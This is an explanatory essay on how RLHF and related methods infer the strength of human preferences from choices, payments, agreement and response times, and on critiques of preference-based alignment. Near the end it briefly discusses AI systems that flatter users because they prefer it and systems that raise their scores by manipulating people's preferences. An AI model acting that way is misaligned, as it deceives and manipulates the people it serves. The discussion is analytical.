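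The usual method for language models, the systems behind chatbots, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot how to lay out a garden, and it produces two answers. She picks the one she prefers, and many other people do the same for other questions. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to its original behaviour. The scores act as a utility function, and the gaps between them represent strength of preference, although Ana only reported which answer she preferred.

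### From choices to gaps

The gaps come from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that people choose with some randomness, and that they pick the better option more reliably when the difference is larger. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the rewards of two answers, the chance that someone picks *a* is

*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

Here β is the person's consistency. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks the answer with the higher reward. To infer rewards from choices, we take the natural logarithm of the odds. Developers usually set β to 1, so if someone picks *a* 90 percent of the time, the inferred reward gap is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and if she picks it 60 percent of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

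A computer finds these gaps by scoring possible values against the choices. Each choice adds a penalty, which is larger the less likely that choice was under the model. Suppose people chose *a* nine times out of ten. A gap of 0 gives a total penalty of 6.93, a gap of 2.20 gives 3.25 and a gap of 4 gives 4.18. The penalty is higher for a gap of 4 than for 2.20 because a gap of 4 makes the one choice of *b* very unlikely.

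In practice, most pairs of answers get only one choice. If that choice is *a*, the gap that fits it best is infinitely large. The reward model produces moderate gaps because it has to give similar numbers to similar answers. If people picked the more polite answer in nine out of ten different pairs, it learns a gap of about 2.20 for politeness. The strength it assigns to Ana's preference therefore depends partly on what other people chose between other answers.

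### Steady choices and strong preferences

Suppose Ana and Ben see the same two answers many times, and Ana picks *a* 90 percent of the time while Ben picks it 60 percent of the time. If β is 1 for both of them, her preference is more than five times as strong as his. But the formula contains only the product of β and the gap. If Ana's β is 5.4 and Ben's is 1, both have a gap of 0.41, and she chooses more consistently, perhaps because Ben is tired or skims the answers. Showing them the same pair more times would make the estimates of the two percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

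Setting β to 1 for everyone therefore puts people on one scale. Anyone who picks one of two options 75 percent of the time gets a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, between them. This makes the just-noticeable difference equal for everyone, which Argenziano and Gilboa's rule does on purpose. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that they treat attentive people as if they cared more.

Choices are a better guide to the strengths of one person's preferences, if she is equally consistent in all her choices. Even then, they reveal little about how strong a preference is if she never chooses against it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare removing an obvious spelling mistake from an answer with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns about the same strength to both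 preferences.

### Pooling people who disagree

RLHF usually fits one reward model to everyone's choices. Suppose 60 percent of people mildly prefer answer A, 40 percent strongly prefer answer B, and everyone always picks their favourite. A then wins 60 percent of the choices and gets a reward 0.41 higher than B's. But if a strong preference counts three times as much as a mild one, the sum of preferences favours B, by 1.2 (0.4 × 3) to 0.6 (0.6 × 1).

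The result can change if people sometimes pick the answer they like less. In the next table, the gap in reward is 1 for each supporter of A and 3 for each supporter of B, and everyone is equally consistent. Developers then fit a single reward model with β set to 1.

| Everyone's consistency (β) | Share of choices for A | Fitted reward of A minus B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.5% | −0.06 | B |
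| 1 | 45.8% | −0.17 | B |
| 3 | 57.2% | 0.29 | A |
| Everyone always picks their favourite | 60% | 0.41 | A |

When people choose erratically, those with strong preferences choose against them less often than those with mild ones. The pooled share then reflects strength and favours the same answer as the sum. When people choose very consistently, they follow even mild preferences almost every time, so the pooled share becomes a majority vote. Careful annotators (the people who make these choices) can therefore produce data that reveal less about strength. But erratic choices help only if everyone is equally erratic. If the supporters of B were less attentive than the supporters of A, their preference would look weaker than it is.

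The three-to-one figure is also an assumption. A developer who accepts the premises of Harsanyi's theorem has to use a weighted sum, but the theorem doesn't specify the weights, and a list of choices doesn't contain them.

### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the results of pooling can be. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted system could achieve to the average utility of the system the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means people could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

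Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one choice, however many people take part. Suppose β is 5. For 20 percent of people, answer *a* is worth 1 and every other answer is worth 0. For the remaining 80 percent, *a* is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.1. The minority almost always picks *a*, while the majority picks it 38 percent of the time, because 0.1 is a small difference. Overall, *a* wins half of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between the other answers, so those comparisons also split evenly. The average utility of *a* is 0.2, which is 2.5 times that of any other answer (0.08), but no training method could learn this from data in which every comparison splits evenly.

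Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of any method is at least (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)) when each person makes one choice and there are many possible answers. This lower limit is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.00 when β is 10. If each person makes several choices, a method could do better by noticing which choices come from the same person. In the example, the people who reliably pick *a* are the same people who choose at random between the other answers. But the limit still applies to any method that seldom selects an answer that loses to each of the others by a majority, including both RLHF and its main rival in the paper.

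That rival, Nash learning from human feedback, searches for a mix of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other permitted mix. Its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum. RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β, and can be far higher when developers require the trained system to stay close to the original.

For example, suppose β is 5 and a question has three possible answers, which two groups of people value as follows.

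| | Detailed answer | Plain answer | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 percent of people | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 percent of people | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Almost all the comparisons in the data are between the detailed answer and either the plain answer or the joke. The joke wins 3.6 percent of its comparisons, mostly thanks to the few people who love it, and the plain answer wins 3.2 percent, so the reward model ranks the joke above the plain answer. This does no harm if the system can give the detailed answer. But suppose the original system hardly ever gives it, and the limit on how much training can change the system keeps it rare. Training then steers the system towards the joke, whose average utility is 0.03, instead of the plain answer, at 0.194. If people had compared the two directly, they would have picked the plain answer 71 percent of the time.

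These results concern the worst possible populations, so they don't show how much utility existing chatbots lose. They also rely on comparisons between people. Gölz and colleagues can average utilities only because they assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. If the 3 percent cared a hundred times more about everything than the model allows, the joke might be the better answer.

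### Payments and agreement as signals of strength

Because choices leave so much open, researchers have collected other signals alongside them, much as a walk or a payment can add to what someone's ranking shows. Whitfill and Slocum first prove that choices alone aren't enough, even when only one person's preferences matter. Suppose two chatbots differ on two questions, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which question matters more, so they prefer different chatbots. Because they make the same choices between answers, any method that uses only those choices gives both developers the same chatbot, and one of them gets the chatbot they like less.

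Such trade-offs do occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from the same choices without a separate reward model. The fit improved on average but got worse on 27 percent of the examples.

They therefore asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that naming a sum added roughly 6 to 10 percent to the time each example took. In one high-value case, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only an error message. In a low-value case, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" and one was more formal.

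In a small test, labellers compared pairs of simple models that differed on only three questions, and also said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments selected the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and training on plain choices did so in 83.3 percent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments led to the right model 92 percent of the time and plain choices 33 percent. Both counted as right if the labeller found the models equally good.

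Whitfill and Slocum also trained a language model on the real payments. It produced the preferred answer about as often as one trained on plain choices (51.6 percent compared with 51.1). When they weighted each case by its payment, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. The model trained on payments did worse where the answers differed only in style (55.6 percent compared with 66.7), as we would expect if training on payments sacrificed small improvements for larger ones.

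However, the payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that $5 is worth five times as much as $1. The method also divides each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which is close to the equal variance rule. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by proving that rescaling one developer's utilities changes nothing, but rescaling each labeller's payments separately before pooling them can change the result. Rescaling them separately makes sense if the labellers are all estimating what one developer wants, which is how Whitfill and Slocum prefer to describe the task. Their results are good evidence that payments show which improvements matter more, but they don't show which labeller cares more.

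*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) requires less of a signal, using only its order within a group of similar comparisons. For example, if Ana takes 1.2 seconds to choose between one pair of answers and 2.3 seconds for another, the method trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the answers in the first pair. It never compares her times with Ben's. This resembles Gerasimou's orderings of differences, but the method still fits a single reward function to everyone, so it assumes that Ana and Ben share underlying preferences.

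Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals on choices by 227 annotators, with four people judging each pair of answers. They then measured how well the reward models did on a separate benchmark.

| Signal of strength | Change from plain choices, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | +3.0 |
| The annotator's own statement that her preference was slight or clear | +0.6, which could easily be chance |

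Response times worked poorly as a signal, perhaps because the annotators also had to fill in categories and reasons while they were being timed. When the signal was agreement, the method used about 30 percent fewer pairs to match the benchmark score of ordinary training.

Agreement probably doesn't measure strength of preference. Four people who all slightly prefer the same answer agree completely, while four people with strong preferences who split two against two look indifferent. Agreement probably helps because people tend to agree about plain mistakes, which a benchmark also penalises. When people want different things, agreement shows how many are on each side, which the pooled choices in the 60/40 example already showed.

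### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model describes this with a running tally. When Ana compares two answers, the tally moves towards the better one at a speed equal to the difference in reward, while random noise pushes it back and forth. She chooses an answer when the tally reaches that answer's boundary. With suitable units, the chance of each choice is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

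Response times are most useful when choices are almost certain. Ana picks the better answer 99.3 percent of the time with a gap of 5, and more than 99.99 percent of the time with a gap of 10. It might take thousands of choices to tell these gaps apart. But her average decision takes 0.099 in the model's units with a gap of 5 and 0.050 with a gap of 10, about half as long. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that, for simple reward functions, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but polynomially when response times are added. They tested the approach on preferences between images.

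Response times can also help separate caution from strength of preference. Suppose Ana and Ben both pick the better answer 90 percent of the time, but Ben takes four times as long to decide. If the noise is the same for both, the model implies that Ben's boundary is twice as far away and his tally moves half as fast. In the model, this means his preference is half as strong as Ana's, but he is as reliable because he waits for more evidence.

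This inference requires an assumption about noise that we can't check with response times. If we double the speed of Ben's tally, the size of its noise and the distance to his boundaries, he makes the same choices in the same times, but the gap between his rewards is twice as large. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system can't always adapt to new kinds of people from choices alone, and that adding response times can solve this. Its model assumes a common unit, because it gives everyone the same noise and the same boundaries.

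### Inferring goals from behaviour

A machine could also learn from what people do instead of asking them to choose between answers. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from her behaviour, usually by assuming that she pursues them well, apart from some random error. In a common version, the probability that she takes an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its value. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

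People also make systematic errors. Suppose Ana plants seedlings in deep shade every spring, and they die. She may want a garden and misjudge the light. She may want dead seedlings and choose an effective way to get them. Or she may hate gardens but act against her own goals, planting seedlings to try to get rid of gardens. Her behaviour alone is compatible with all three explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general result. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what someone wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the machine knows what the person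 would do in every situation.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, also fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Both parts of the true explanation of Ana's behaviour can be reversed, so that she wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans to get the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer. Some absurd explanations have even shorter programs than the true one. For example, the explanation that Ana wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds needs no description of her mistakes.

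Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, which people also rely on when they interpret each other. The result matters for the strength of preferences as well as their direction. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To infer strength of preference from those amounts, a machine would have to know how much of each was due to the digits.

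Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and mental effort. Someone who misjudges the light may have saved herself an afternoon of measuring, but someone who always does the worst thing for her goals isn't using her time or effort well, so the reversed explanation becomes unlikely. The assumption is sensible but still normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It also allows errors about strength, since a careless choice could mean either that Ana cared little or that thinking was hard for her that day.

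We can also infer a person's preferences from what they already value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that we can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if we have never seen him near one, because we know he values his health. We can use the same reasoning to estimate how strong a preference is. Suppose having the flu is 10 units worse for Miriam than not having it, and she believes a vaccination would lower her risk from 30 to 5 percent. If the vaccination matters to her only for this reason, its value to her is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 units. If she learns she is already immune, that value falls to 0, though she dislikes the flu as much as before. A system that recorded only how much she wanted the vaccination couldn't predict that change. The method still needs a starting value for the flu, and we can't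 compare Miriam's 10 units with anyone else's.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. If they are right, measuring preferences better would not help. They describe as "preferentist" those approaches that treat human values as preferences, treat rationality as satisfying those preferences as fully as possible, and try to make AI systems safe by matching them to the preferences of one or more people.

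One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that a preference doesn't include the reasons for it. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer the same answer equally strongly, Ana because it is accurate and Ben because it is funny. The reward model represents their preferences with the same numbers, but they will disagree about an answer that is funny and false. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people often construct preferences from their reasons when a question comes up, so the preferences can change with the context.

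They also argue that some values have no common measure. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy and facing a severe risk of poverty, or moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may be unable to say which is better, yet not consider them equally good. An annotator who must pick one of two answers can't report this, and her choice goes into the data like any other.

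Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards. Later papers extend the criticism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current training methods treat preferences as if they were uniform and never changed. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that users may prefer flattery to truth. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to fix training by measuring the strength of preferences. Ana may strongly want to hear that her planting scheme is brilliant, and a system that measured this wish more accurately would flatter her more.

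*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system can also satisfy preferences by changing them, and that a standard based only on satisfaction can't distinguish this from respecting what people want. In the 60/40 example, a system that always gives answer A could raise its score by persuading the supporters of B to care less.

The best reply accepts much of this but keeps a smaller role for preferences. People have to choose the standards, and they will disagree about them, some much more strongly than others. Anyone negotiating how blunt an assistant should be still has to ask how much bluntness bothers one group and how much vagueness bothers another. Standards can also conflict. "Be honest" and "be kind" don't determine what to say about a bad planting scheme, and a trained system makes some trade-off between them whether or not anyone has chosen it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves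 allow reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, goes further and argues that AI should not follow aggregated preferences, since even coherent and legitimate ones often lead societies into dysfunction. But it defends its own standards, such as accuracy over flattery, as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. This defense still relies on preferences, though more considered ones, so it leaves open whose reflection counts and for how much.

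The critique is convincing against treating a quick choice between two answers as the final goal of training, but less so against using such choices as evidence. One way to use them as evidence is De Font-Reaulx's approach of inferring what people want while also modelling why they want it. Developers could also ask annotators narrower questions, such as which answer is more accurate, and decide separately how much accuracy should count.

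### What to record and check

Many of these problems are hard to detect afterwards because the data no longer contain the necessary information. A developer who stores only the majority's choice for each pair can't tell a 60/40 split from unanimity. The following records take little effort to keep.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A code for the person who made each choice | Estimating each person's consistency and seeing who disagrees with whom |
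| Every choice, including ties and "can't compare" | Telling mild agreement, real division and missing comparisons apart |
| How often each pair of answers came up | Finding answers that people never compared directly, like the joke and the plain answer |
| The exact question | Separating what people enjoy from what they judge accurate or useful |
| Response times, and any other tasks done meanwhile | Comparing times within one person under similar conditions |
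| Any rescaling of people's answers | Seeing what weight each person received |

Annotators should see some pairs more than once, far enough apart to forget their earlier choice. A few repeats are weak evidence, since someone who picks an answer 60 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of picking it at least nine times out of ten. Including pairs with a clear right answer, such as a correct sum and an incorrect one, also helps. If Ben gets many of these wrong, inattention probably explains part of his 60 percent elsewhere. But as with the grey squares, someone who is careless with sums may still be careful with questions that matter to him.

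A developer who adds a signal of preference strength should also train with a shuffled version of it, because an improvement over ordinary training doesn't prove that the signal contains information about strength. Kaufmann and colleagues ran this check with random rankings, which improved accuracy on held-out choices from the same collection, though not on a separate benchmark.

Finally, the developer can vary the weights and see whether the result changes, as with the multiplier on Ben's utilities. In the 60/40 example, B has the higher total if its supporters' preferences are more than 1.5 times as strong as those of A's supporters.

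Unlike the courtyard, which can have only one plan, a chatbot can give answer A to the people who prefer it and answer B to the others. If an answer affects only the person who asked, developers can learn each user's preferences separately and avoid comparing their strength between people. They still need that comparison for behaviour that all users share, such as which requests the system refuses, and for answers that affect someone other than the user.
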